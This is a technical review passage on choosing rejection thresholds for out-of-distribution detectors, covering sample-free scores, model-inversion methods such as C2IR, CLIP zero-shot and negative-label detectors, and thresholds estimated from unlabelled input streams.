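For ImageNet, Begon and Geurts used pretrained networks distributed with PyTorch, which is close to the situation of a user who has a network but no in-distribution data. They ranked the 18 scores, the sum and the supervised comparison on each OOD dataset and averaged the ranks. Depending on the architecture, the average rank was 4.3 to 5.4 for the sum, 3.4 to 4.9 for ODIN, 11.6 to 13.4 for the maximum probability, and 3.1 to 5.1 for a variant of the angle score that uses only the features that count in favour of the predicted class.

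Begon and Geurts warn in a conference poster that sample-free detection is not suited to hard OOD tasks, such as recognising new classes whose images closely resemble the ID ones. The departure scores were useless in their tests on this task.

### A score from the last layer's weights

ClaFR, a method by Wang and colleagues, applies singular value decomposition to the last layer's weight matrix W, which has one column per class. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions in feature space and gives each a singular value, which is large if the class weights extend far in that direction. ClaFR keeps the directions with the largest singular values until those values make up about 90% of the total. Features along the kept directions have the most influence on which class the network predicts.

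For a new input with features u, the detector measures how much of u lies within the kept directions. If their vectors are the columns of a matrix U_M, then, with the sign reversed, the score is

h(x) = −‖uU_M‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose there are three features and ClaFR keeps the first two axes. An input with features (3, 4, 0) scores −5, because its whole length lies in the kept plane. An input with features (0, 3, 4) has the same length but scores −3, so the detector treats it as more likely to be OOD.

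With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ClaFR's average AUROC over five OOD datasets was 89.3%, compared with 82.0% for the softmax score. ClaFR's FPR95 ranged from 17.3% on photographs of textures to 72.1% on ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set. With the CIFAR-10 network, its average AUROC was 96.3% and its FPR95 was 23.5%. With the CIFAR-100 network, the figures were 82.8% and 68.4%.

Wang and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, and used a similar method for the CIFAR networks. A user who downloads an ordinary network may get weaker results. The closest test of this case used officially released weights for MobileNet, a small network. ClaFR's AUROC was 83.6%, less than a point above the next-best method, and its FPR95 was 54.2%.

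The paper leaves the scale of the score unclear. Its pseudocode first scales every feature vector to length 1, but the score formula uses the unscaled vector. With scaling, the two inputs above would score −1 and −0.6 instead of −5 and −3, and all scores would lie between −1 and 0. Scaling can also change how inputs rank when their feature vectors differ in length. Wang and colleagues report AUROC and FPR95 but no threshold, and readers could use a published threshold only if they knew which version of the score it applied to.

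### Where the threshold would have to be

To show how hard it is to choose a threshold, Begon and Geurts published the quartiles of their image scores on a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | CIFAR-10 (ID): first quartile, median, third quartile | Tiny ImageNet (OOD): first quartile, median, third quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.000, 0.000, 0.003 | 0.014, 0.112, 0.339 |
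| Entropy | 0.000, 0.004, 0.036 | 0.123, 0.628, 1.233 |
| Temperature-1000 | 0.898, 0.898, 0.899 | 0.899, 0.899, 0.899 |
| Angle | 0.267, 0.314, 0.391 | 0.479, 0.577, 0.657 |
| Departure from means | 9.38, 10.36, 11.49 | 8.72, 9.63, 10.78 |
| Departure from deviations | 7.69, 8.12, 8.66 | 7.85, 8.39, 9.11 |
| Sum | −153.4, −138.5, −123.0 | −120.6, −96.9, −79.2 |

The temperature-1000 score has almost the same quartiles on both datasets, although its AUROC is 83.5%. The differences are in the fourth decimal place. After division by 1,000 the logits are all close to zero, and the score is approximately

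1 − 1/K − (z_k − z̄) / (1,000 K),

where z̄ is the average logit, which is close to zero in practice. With ten classes, a whole unit of logit changes the score by only 0.0001. According to Begon and Geurts's supplement, the predicted class's logit on this network was typically about 10.2 for ID images, give or take 2.2, so most ID scores lie within 0.0002 of 0.8990. A user might reasonably pick 0.89 or 0.90 as a threshold. The first would reject practically every input, and the second would accept every input.

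The sum has a much wider spread. A threshold of −122 would accept slightly more than 75% of the ID images and reject slightly more than 75% of the Tiny ImageNet images. Accepting 95% of the ID images requires a higher threshold. If the ID scores were roughly normal, it would be about −101, and the detector would reject a little over half of the Tiny ImageNet images. But this estimate uses the ID quartiles, and nobody could guess −101 from the network alone.

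The user does know that the sum averages 0 on noise, by construction. This helps little, because both sets of photographs are far from noise and comparatively close to each other. The sum has 14 terms, each with a standard deviation of 1 on noise, so its standard deviation is at most 14. A cautious user might set the threshold three times that far below zero, at −42. The detector would then reject nearly all noise but accept more than three quarters of the Tiny ImageNet images.

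Another option is to borrow a threshold from a similar network. The supplement gives the predicted class's logit for all three CIFAR-10 architectures: 11.3 ± 2.5 for ResNet-50, 12.0 ± 3.4 for WideResNet and 10.2 ± 2.2 for DenseNet-121. If these spreads are standard deviations across images and the logits are roughly normal, a logit threshold that accepts 95% of ID images on the ResNet would accept about 91% on the DenseNet, and one set the same way on the WideResNet would accept about 96%. Both rates are fairly close to the 95% target, but all three networks were trained on the same images with the same procedure. A hospital would need a second network as closely related to its own, along with that network's ID scores.

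Begon and Geurts conclude in their poster that "some calibration is still needed", and they advise users to collect a few inputs after release.

### Why a known range is not enough

The 0.95-quantile of a bounded score can lie anywhere in the score's range, so knowing the range is not enough to set a threshold. With ten classes, the maximum-probability score runs from 0 to 0.9, and a threshold halfway, at 0.45, would accept more than three quarters of the Tiny ImageNet images. The same guess works much better for the angle score, which is also bounded. A threshold of 0.5 would accept more than 75% of ID images and reject between 50% and 75% of the Tiny ImageNet images. The user could not tell from the two ranges which guess would work better.

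The network's published accuracy adds a little information if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that classes given a 90% probability are correct 90% of the time. The average maximum-probability score over ID inputs then equals the error rate. Dividing the error rate by 0.05, as with SNGP's mean ID score, gives a threshold that is guaranteed to accept at least 95% of ID inputs. The DenseNet-121 networks had an average error rate of 5.7% on CIFAR-10, which gives a threshold of 1.14. This is above the highest possible score, so the detector would never reject anything. The real 95% threshold is probably far lower, since three quarters of the ID images scored 0.003 or less.

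### Guarantees from a mean and a variance

Suppose a developer published the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the ID scores. Cantelli's inequality then limits how many ID inputs can score far above the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution:

P(h(x) > μ + kσ | x is ID) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

The right-hand side is 0.05 when k is √19, or 4.36. A threshold 4.36 standard deviations above the mean therefore accepts at least 95% of ID inputs. In the normal example, this threshold rejects only Φ(2 − 4.36), or 0.9%, of OOD inputs, so the detector would catch fewer than one of the hospital's 50 bad scans on average.

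The inequality cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose slightly more than 5% of ID inputs score just under 4.36 standard deviations above the mean, and all the others share one score slightly below the mean. Any noticeably lower threshold would then accept less than 95% of ID inputs. Real scores are rarely distributed this way, and a user who assumes a more ordinary shape can set a much lower threshold. For example, if the distribution has a single peak, the user can apply a stronger version of the inequality, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality.

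| Assumption about ID scores | Threshold for at least 95% acceptance | OOD rejection rate in the normal example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mean and standard deviation are known | 4.36 | 0.9% |
| The distribution also has a single peak | 2.81 | 21% |
| The distribution is normal | 1.645 | 64% |

Most of the detector's usefulness thus depends on the assumed shape.

Such a user does not normally have the mean and standard deviation of the scores either. The statistics in batch-normalization layers describe each channel's activations separately. A score combines many activations, so its distribution also depends on how they vary together, which the stored statistics do not include. Suppose a score averages the squares of 100 standardised activations, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The 0.95-quantile of the score is 1.24 if the activations are independent and 3.84 if they are always equal,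 but the stored means and variances are the same in both cases. If the activations are always equal, a user who assumed independence and set the threshold at 1.24 would accept only about 74% of ID inputs.

The stored statistics do give the mean of one of Begon and Geurts's scores, the average of y² over all positions and channels. Standardisation makes this mean about 1 for ID inputs, so at most 5% of them can score above 20. A threshold of 20 therefore accepts at least 95% of ID inputs, provided that new ones resemble the training data.

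This guarantee is useless in practice. When the score is computed on the input pixels, the stored mean for CIFAR-10 is close to 0.5 and the standard deviation is close to 0.25. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so y² can hardly exceed 4, and the detector would accept every image. When the score is computed on all layers, it ranks inputs in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 27.5% for the DenseNet-121 against Tiny ImageNet.

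The same reasoning shows that the published quartiles don't match the formula. M² cannot exceed the average of y² over the same channel, so the departure from stored means should average at most about 1 on ID images, but the published median is 10.36. The software probably summed over the layers instead of averaging over all channels as the formula does. Someone who implemented the formula but took a threshold from the published values would accept far too many inputs.

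### Images synthesised from the network

Instead of deriving the quantile from stored numbers, a user could try to recreate ID inputs and calculate their scores. Model inversion produces images from a trained network by running the usual procedure backwards, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels. Chen and colleagues built their 2023 detector, C2IR (short for Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing), on this technique. It works as follows:

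1. Start with an image of random noise and choose a class, such as "bird".
2. Adjust the pixels step by step to lower a loss with two parts. The first is the cross-entropy for the chosen class, which is low when the network confidently answers "bird". The second measures how far the image's channel means and variances are from those stored in each batch-normalization layer.
3. Repeat this to get 2,500 images per class.
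4. For each class and layer, average the activations over these images, giving more weight to channels with more influence on the class's output.
5. For a new input, find the predicted class c and measure how far the input's own weighted average a_l(x) lies from the stored one, ā_l,c, in each layer l. The score is h(x) = Σ α_l |a_l(x) − ā_l,c|.

The layer weights α_l also come from the inversion. A layer gets a larger weight if the class's output was more sensitive to that layer's activations as the inversion turned noise into an image.

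Chen and colleagues tested C2IR with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and seven OOD datasets.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Average OOD rejection rate at 95% ID acceptance | OOD rejection rate on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 93.7% | 53.6% | 41.4% |
| ODIN | 90.4% | 69.7% | 35.3% |
| Energy | 94.8% | 71.2% | 50.1% |
| C2IR | 97.5% | 86.2% | 58.9% |

These are strong results for a detector that uses no real images, especially as Chen and colleagues tuned ODIN on the training data. But they come from one network and one ID dataset, and four of the seven OOD datasets are resized or cropped versions of two collections, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs are most like the ID ones, C2IR missed 41% of OOD images.

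The rejection rates also depend on a threshold that C2IR's intended user could not have set, because Chen and colleagues chose it so that the detector accepted 95% of the real CIFAR-10 test images. They also report a detection accuracy of 93.8%, a metric usually calculated with the best threshold for each OOD dataset separately. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to evaluations that vary the threshold by OOD dataset, because a user has to choose one threshold for all inputs.

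### Could synthesised images replace a calibration sample?

A user of C2IR already has 25,000 synthesised images and could easily synthesise some more, compute their scores and set the threshold at the 0.95-quantile. No one seems to have published an experiment that sets a threshold this way and then measures how many real ID inputs the detector accepts.

The conformal guarantee would not apply, because it requires calibration inputs from the ID distribution. The threshold could be too low or too high. Inversion optimises images to produce confident outputs and match the stored statistics, so synthesised images may well have lower and less varied scores than real ones. If their scores in the normal example had the correct mean of 0 but a standard deviation of only 0.5, the threshold would be 0.82, and the detector would accept only 79% of real ID inputs. But synthesised images can also contain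 strange textures that make them look OOD. If their scores had mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the threshold would be 2.645, and the detector would accept 99.6% of real ID inputs but reject only 26% of OOD ones.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the difference between real and synthesised images matters. They gave only synthesised images to three existing detectors that normally learn from ID training data. The detectors' average AUROCs on three OOD datasets were 46.1%, 65.4% and 87.1%, compared with 98.9% for C2IR. They attribute the lower scores to a shift in distribution between the synthesised images and real ones. C2IR is less affected because it uses only averages over the synthesised images. A threshold at the 0.95-quantile depends on the highest scores, which can be inaccurate even when the average is accurate.

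The highest ID scores belong to the least typical inputs, such as a scan of a patient who moved or whose anatomy is unusual. Synthesised images would have to include enough of these. *PRISM* (2025), a method for training a new network from an old one without the original data, aims for both precision, which means that the synthesised images stay close to the ID distribution, and recall, which means that they cover its variety. It improves precision by steering an image generator with an energy function, and recall by having a language model write varied prompts. But if the steering removes every image with a high energy score, a threshold on that score will be too low, because real ID inputs sometimes have high scores.

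Image generators draw on knowledge that the classifier lacks, which can lead them to produce the wrong images. For example, the ImageNet class "kite" refers to a bird of prey, but a generator given only the word may draw the toy. A threshold set on pictures of toy kites would be a poor guide to the scores of real ID inputs. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025), which uses this example, combines a generator with a trained classifier to make images that match the classifier's domain and classes. Its experiments also cover classifiers trained on paintings, cartoons, manga and caricatures, for which ordinary photographs would be the wrong kind of image.

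Testing the idea would take little work. Chen and colleagues had both the synthesised images and 10,000 real ones, so they could have set a threshold on the synthesised images and counted how many real ones it accepted. A test on one network would not be conclusive, but if the difference between the intended and actual acceptance rates were similar across many networks, a user without ID inputs could correct for it.

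## Setting a threshold when only class names are known

CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs and represents images and texts as vectors in the same space. To classify an image, the user puts each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a finch" and picks the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

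One of the names always matches best, even if the image shows a tree and all the names are birds. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned the quality of the best match into a score, maximum concept matching (MCM), which needs no images from the task. If s₁ to s_K are the image's cosine similarities to the K names, then, with the sign reversed,

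h(x) = 1 − max exp(s_i/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)).

This is the softmax score with similarities in place of logits. The temperature τ is a setting, which Ming and colleagues leave at 1.

The softmax takes an image's similarity to every class name into account, while a simpler score would use only the highest similarity. An image with a similarity of 0.25 to "finch" and 0.24 to every other name is a worse match than one with 0.25 to "finch" and 0.15 to the others, but the simpler score would rate them equally. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID, the softmax lowered the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 69.1% to 42.7%. With 37 breeds of cats and dogs as ID, the simpler score was slightly better.

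### How the number of names changes the score

CLIP's similarities mostly fall in a narrow range, between 0.1 and 0.3 according to Ming and colleagues. At a temperature of 1, the score therefore stays just below its maximum of 1 − 1/K, as an ordinary classifier's score does at a temperature of 1000. The table shows the score of a hypothetical image with a similarity of 0.30 to one name and 0.20 to all the others.

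| Class names K | Highest possible score | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.269 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.768 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9890 | 0.973 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.9989 | 0.9973 | 0.043 |

A threshold therefore becomes useless if the number of class names changes, for example from 100 to 10 or 1,000, or if the temperature changes. The ranking of inputs is much less sensitive to these changes. Ming and colleagues found similar detection performance at all temperatures from 0.5 to 100.

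Knowing the range of the similarities narrows the threshold. With 100 names and similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, every score must lie between 0.9878 and 0.9900, but the scores of ID and OOD images both fall in this small interval. For 100 ImageNet classes, Ming and colleagues estimated from a plot that the threshold for accepting 95% of ID images was about 0.989.

At a temperature of 1, the score is approximately 1 − (1 + g)/K, where g is the average gap between the highest similarity and the others. The estimate of 0.989 corresponds to a gap of about 0.1, although rounding alone allows anything from 0.05 to 0.15. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses the average gap as the score, which removes the division by K. A threshold on the gap could still be wrong for a different list of names, because adding names that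 resemble the correct one shrinks the gap.

Liang and colleagues improve their score by averaging over only the closest-matching names, and they use up to 100 in-distribution images to decide how many names to include. Anyone with these images could also use them to set the threshold.

### Where the reported thresholds come from

Researchers call these detectors "zero-shot" because they use no ID images, but the FPR95 values in their papers depend on a threshold set with ID images. Ming and colleagues choose the threshold so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID data, such as 95%. With CLIP and the MCM score, they report an average FPR95 of 0.08% for 196 car models, 0.33% for 10 ImageNet classes and 32.6% for 100 ImageNet classes.

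*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a survey, calls detection "few-shot" if it uses a few ID images during training or inference. A user who collects ID images to set the threshold is therefore arguably no longer doing zero-shot detection, even if the score itself requires none.

Later papers follow the same practice. Liang and colleagues write the threshold as λ in their decision rule without explaining how a user should choose it. *OT-DETECTOR* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which reports an average FPR95 of 23.7% on ImageNet, does the same. Its threshold would also have to change with the number of test images, because it scores the whole test set at once. It gives each of n images a weight of 1/n and uses optimal transport to distribute this weight over the class names. One part of the score is the largest amount that goes from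 an image to a single name, which cannot exceed 1/n. With ten times as many images, this part is about a tenth as large.

In their survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classify 23 methods and write the threshold in their decision rule as γ. They do not include how to choose γ among either the limitations of current work or the future directions. The three limitations they list are that CLIP may have seen the OOD classes during training, the benchmarks are too easy, and the training data are noisy. Their future directions include medical signals and safety in mines.

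### A cut-off from negative class names

A user can avoid choosing a numeric threshold by also giving CLIP negative names, which are names of things that are not ID. If only dogs are ID, for example, the user rejects an image that matches "wolf" better than "dog". *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) tried this with the names of the actual OOD classes, which a user rarely knows. Researchers have since found several ways to obtain negative names.

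ZOC, the method in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (2021), uses a text decoder to generate words for what each image may contain, based on the image's vector. The score is the total softmax probability of the generated words that are not ID class names.

CLIPN, from *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023), adds a second text encoder that learns the meaning of prompts such as "a photo of no dog". It has two decision rules that its developers call "threshold-free". Competing-to-win finds the best-matching class and rejects the image if the "no" prompt for that class fits better than the ordinary one. Agreeing-to-differ uses the "no" prompts to compute a probability for an extra "unknown" class, and rejects the image if that probability is higher than the probability of every named class.

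NegLabel takes its negative names from a dictionary. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, select a large number of words that differ most in meaning from the ID names. The score, with its sign reversed, is the share of the softmax that goes to negative names:

h(x) = N / (P + N),

where P is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the ID names, N is the same sum over the negative names, and τ is 0.01.

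A threshold of 0.5 rejects an image when the negative names together outweigh the ID names, but it does not correspond to any particular ID acceptance rate. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) states that the NegLabel threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images is 0.09 (0.91 in the paper's sign convention). At 0.5, the detector would accept at least as many ID images but also more OOD images.

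The score also depends on the number of negative names. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to one of 1,000 ID names and 0.20 to every other name, ID or negative. With 8,500 negative names, about as many as Ansari and colleagues start with, its score is 0.27. With twice as many it is 0.42, and with three times as many it is 0.53. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore accept the image in the first two cases and reject it in the third.

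Negative names can also match ID images better than the ID names do. In an example from Ansari and colleagues, a photograph of a daisy has a similarity of 0.319 to the ID name "daisy" and 0.348 to the negative name "blue-eyed african daisy". A photograph of a beach matches "costa rica" better than "beach", and one of a bee on a flower matches the name of a flower better than "bee". An existing detector wrongly rejected all three images.

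NegRefine addresses these errors in two ways. It uses a language model to find and remove negative names that are proper nouns or subcategories of an ID name. In the ImageNet experiment, this removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories. It also checks whether an ID name and a negative name describe the image better together than the negative name does alone. For the bee, "bee and tickseed sunflower" has a similarity of 0.344, compared with 0.319 for "tickseed sunflower", which suggests that the image does contain a bee. The detector converts this comparison into a number between 0 and 1 and gives it twice the weight of the NegLabel score.

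The table shows results with ImageNet as ID, averaged over four OOD datasets.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ZOC | 75.2% | 80.2% |
| MCM | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| CLIPN | 88.6% | 39.4% |
| NegLabel | 89.3% | 35.1% |
| NegRefine | 91.8% | 30.1% |

Ansari and colleagues chose OOD datasets with few mislabelled images. An earlier manual check had found that 59.5% of images sampled from Places, a collection of scenes that Ming and colleagues used as OOD data, showed an ImageNet class. Many of the errors counted in older FPR95 values may therefore be correct decisions.

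NegRefine ranks inputs better than NegLabel but has no natural cut-off. With its sign reversed, the combined score runs from 0 to 3, and the threshold for accepting 95% of ImageNet images is 0.15. The midpoint of 1.5 would be far too lenient. In one of the paper's examples, adding an ID name to the negative name raises an OOD image's similarity by only 0.016, but this alone puts its score below 1.5, so the image would be accepted.

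*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrects for negative names that describe ID images, and *NegAS* (2026) uses negative names suggested by a language model for object detection.

### Carrying a threshold over from ImageNet

*LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (Bendou, Pasdeloup and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to set the threshold when a user names a single class, such as "finch", and wants to accept finches and reject everything else. The MCM score cannot work here, because with one name the softmax is always 1. The method instead rejects an image if its similarity to the name is below a cut-off. In the convention used here, the score is the similarity multiplied by −1.

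One method uses ImageNet images to set a cut-off when there are no images of the in-distribution (ID) class, such as finches. It creates 1,000 artificial tasks, each with one ImageNet class as ID and images of other classes as out-of-distribution (OOD). It then chooses the cut-off that gives the best result over all 1,000 tasks and applies it to new tasks.

This works if the similarity between images and their class name is about the same for every class. Bendou and colleagues tested this assumption on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs organised as a tree, with kingdoms such as plants and animals at the top and about ten thousand species at the bottom. They found that images are less similar to their class name when the class is broader. For example, a photograph of a finch fits "finch" better than "bird".

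An invented example shows the possible effect on acceptance rates. Suppose the similarities of finch photographs to "finch" are normally distributed with mean 0.28 and standard deviation 0.02. A cut-off of 0.247 then accepts 95% of the finch photographs. If the similarities of bird photographs to "bird" are normally distributed with mean 0.25 and the same standard deviation, this cut-off accepts only 56% of the bird photographs.

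In the experiments, the ImageNet cut-off was close to the best one for food, textures and some intermediate levels of the iNaturalist tree, but far from it for other levels and datasets. Only a small range of cut-offs worked well for textures and the broadest iNaturalist classes, while a wider range worked for scenes and satellite images.

### Comparing an image with confusable names

Bendou and colleagues adapt the cut-off to each class by asking a language model for ten things that look similar to that class. For "pug", the answers include French bulldog, boxer and Pekingese, and for "abbey", cathedral, monastery and castle. These names are deliberately close to the ID names so that they mark the edge of the class, whereas NegLabel looks for negative names far from the ID names.

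The detector averages the ten text vectors and compares the image with both this average and the class name. The image's similarity to the average is the cut-off, so the cut-off differs from image to image. Averaging worked slightly better than rejecting an image whenever any of the ten names fitted it better than the class name did, probably because a single bad suggestion has less effect on an average.

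The comparison has an obvious weakness. A photograph of a car resembles neither a pug nor a boxer, but it may happen to be a little closer to "pug", and the detector would then accept it. Bendou and colleagues therefore use the average of the two cut-offs:

cut-off = ½ × (similarity to the confusable names) + ½ × (ImageNet cut-off).

Suppose the ImageNet cut-off is 0.25 and the car has a similarity of 0.16 to "pug" and 0.15 to the confusable names. The comparison alone accepts the car, but the combined cut-off is 0.20, so the detector rejects it.

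### Results on six datasets

Bendou and colleagues ran 1,000 tasks on each of six datasets. Every task had 100 images, half of them ID. The OOD images came from the same dataset as the ID images, which makes the tasks harder than the usual comparison between unrelated datasets. For iNaturalist, the OOD images came from the closest neighbouring groups in the tree.

The measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 values for the ID and OOD groups. A group's F1 is 2c/(2c + w), where c is the number of its inputs that the detector classifies correctly and w is the detector's total number of errors on both groups. On these tasks, tossing a coin would give a macro F1 of about 50%, and accepting every image would give 33%.

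Neither CLIPN nor ZOC needs validation images, so Bendou and colleagues adapted both for comparison. They also added the ImageNet cut-off to each.

| Dataset | CLIPN | CLIPN with ImageNet cut-off | ZOC | ZOC with ImageNet cut-off | Confusable names with ImageNet cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 42.5% | 50.0% | 55.1% | 53.8% | 60.3% |
| SUN (scenes) | 82.1% | 94.7% | 93.6% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
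| Food | 68.8% | 87.5% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 94.2% |
| Textures | 52.4% | 72.1% | 73.9% | 77.5% | 78.2% |
| Pets | 66.0% | 82.2% | 88.5% | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 64.6% | 73.6% | 65.4% | 64.8% | 59.7% |
| Average | 62.7% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 79.6% |

The combined method was best on four datasets and worst on satellite images. Bendou and colleagues blame the images' low resolution, and also note that the language model's suggestions often did not match the other classes in the dataset. For "river", it suggested canal, fjord and bayou. Replacing the suggestions with the dataset's real class names raised the result to 65.3%.

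Most of the performance comes from the ImageNet cut-off, which alone averaged 78.8%, higher than ZOC. The confusable names reached only 66.2% alone, and adding them to the ImageNet cut-off raised the average by 0.8 points. Gains may be larger on particular datasets, but this small average gain is little evidence that a user must adapt the cut-off to each class.

On the food images, CLIPN ranked the images very well, but its built-in cut-off was in the wrong place. Its AUROC was 98.3%, close to the combined method's 98.8%, but its macro F1 was 25 points lower. Its accuracy was 72%, which is what a detector would get if it accepted every ID image and rejected only 44% of OOD images.

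Bendou and colleagues also compared their method with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around example images of the class. The text-based method performed better even when the support vector machine had 50 images. However, they did not test using those images to set the cut-off for the text-based score, so the result does not show that 50 images are less useful than a class name.

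### The best cut-off depends on the mix of inputs

The threshold that maximises F1 depends on the OOD share p, because each group's errors count in the formula in proportion to the group's size. The table shows the thresholds that maximise macro F1 in the normal example.

| OOD share p | Threshold with the highest macro F1 | ID acceptance rate A | OOD rejection rate R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.74 | 95.9% | 60.3% |
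| 50% | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 0.26 | 60.3% | 95.9% |

The threshold for accepting 95% of ID inputs is 1.645 in every row. If the aim is a high macro F1, a threshold tuned on tasks with an even mix of ID and OOD inputs would be too strict for a hospital where 5% of scans are OOD, and too lenient for a forest camera used to find finches, where nearly every image shows something else.

Bendou and colleagues also varied the share of ID images in their tasks. Their method was less affected than CLIPN and ZOC, which accepted too many OOD images and so did badly when ID images were rare. CLIPN failed almost completely when the share was very small. This suggests that the combined cut-off is a reasonable default across different mixes, but the experiments did not measure what percentage of ID images it accepts.

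A user who wants a fixed acceptance rate could borrow a different cut-off from ImageNet by calculating, for each of many classes about as broad as their own, the similarity that 95% of the images exceed. The median of these values would be a sensible choice, and their spread would show how wrong it might be for a new class. This would probably work better for photographs of birds than for microscope slides of tissue, which look nothing like ImageNet images. Bendou and colleagues warn that their own borrowed cut-off may also fail when the similarities in a new application fall in a very different range.

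## Setting a threshold from unlabelled inputs in use

Once a detector is in use, its user has scores for real inputs but doesn't know which inputs are OOD. A hospital that sends 1,000 scans through its classifier, for example, has 1,000 scores, with those of ID and OOD scans mixed together. Begon and Geurts believe that a user can set a threshold automatically from such scores only with some assumption about the OOD inputs. They suggest either guessing the share of inputs that are OOD or relying on the OOD scores being stable and far from the ID scores.

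### What a mixture of scores reveals

Let G(t) be the share of all incoming inputs that score at most t. OOD inputs make up a share p of the stream, so

G(t) = (1 − p)A(t) + p(1 − R(t)).

With enough inputs, the user can measure G(t) accurately at every t. But the right-hand side contains three unknowns, p, A(t) and R(t), and many combinations of them give the same G(t).

Suppose half of a hospital's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and half follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The hospital would see these scores in the normal example if half of its scans were OOD, and the threshold for accepting 95% of ID scans would then be 1.645. It would see the same scores if all its scans were ID but half came from a scanner whose images score 2 points higher. The right threshold would then be 3.28, and a threshold of 1.645 would reject 34% of ID scans. Collecting more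 scans would not help the hospital distinguish the two cases, because the scores have the same distribution in both.

Assumptions about the shapes of the score distributions can make it possible to find the threshold from the stream. If the user knows that ID and OOD scores are both normal and that ID scores have the lower mean, a large enough stream determines both distributions and p, and therefore the threshold. But real scores are often far from normal. For example, most ID images get a softmax score close to 0, while a few score much higher. A program that fits two normal distributions to such scores could misclassify the higher-scoring ID images as OOD.

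### Estimating the OOD share with the help of ID inputs

Finding p is known in statistics as mixture-proportion estimation. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, study the case where the user has a sample of ID inputs as well as an unlabelled stream. The user looks for a range of scores that OOD inputs hardly ever reach. A smaller share of the stream than of the ID sample falls in that range, and the user can estimate p from the shortfall.

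In the normal example with an OOD share of 5%, half of the ID sample scores at most 0, but only 47.6% of the stream does. Dividing 47.6% by 50% gives 0.952, so the estimate of p is 4.8%. It is slightly too low because a few OOD inputs also score below 0.

The method fails if some OOD inputs are indistinguishable from ID inputs. Suppose p is 10%, but half of the OOD scans have the same score distribution as good scans. The stream then looks exactly like one in which p is 5%. To rule this out, Blanchard, Lee and Scott assume that the OOD distribution is not a mixture that includes the ID distribution. Without that assumption, the data give only a lower limit for p.

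The estimate also needs many inputs when p is small. With 1,000 ID inputs and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the calculation above has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, nearly as large as p. With 100,000 of each, the standard error is about 0.4 points.

None of this helps a user who has no ID inputs, and a user with 1,000 of them can place the 95% threshold directly, without knowing p. An estimate of p is still useful for predicting what share of rejected inputs will be OOD.

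### Rejecting an assumed share of the stream

Begon and Geurts suggest that a user with a good guess of p could set the threshold so that the detector rejects that proportion of the stream. A hospital that expects 5% of its scans to be OOD would score 1,000 scans and reject the 50 with the highest scores.

This does not let the hospital choose its ID acceptance rate. The detector rejects a share (1 − p)(1 − A) + pR of the stream. Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives

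1 − A = p(1 − R) / (1 − p).

The detector rejects one good scan for every bad scan it misses. If it catches 26 of 50 bad scans, the other 24 scans it rejects are good. The acceptance rate thus depends on p and on how well the detector separates the groups. The table shows the results in the normal example when the user's guess of p is exactly right.

| OOD share p | Threshold | ID acceptance rate A | OOD rejection rate R |
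|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.47 | 99.3% | 32% |
| 5% | 1.95 | 97.5% | 52% |
| 10% | 1.72 | 95.7% | 61% |
| 30% | 1.28 | 89.9% | 76% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84% |

A user who wants to accept 95% of ID inputs has to reject a share pR + 0.05(1 − p) of the stream, and so needs to know both p and R. If the detector separates the groups perfectly, R is 1 and the share is p + 0.05(1 − p), which is 14.5% for p = 0.1. In the normal example, where the groups overlap, rejecting 14.5% of the stream would reject 8% of ID inputs instead of 5%.

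A wrong guess of p can do more harm than the overlap. Suppose a detector ranks every input correctly, and its user assumes that p is 0.1 and rejects 14.5% of the stream. If p is really 0.02, the detector rejects all the OOD inputs, but the other 12.5% of the stream it rejects is ID, so it loses about 13% of the ID inputs. If p is really 0.3, it catches at most 48% of the OOD inputs, because there are more of them than it may reject.

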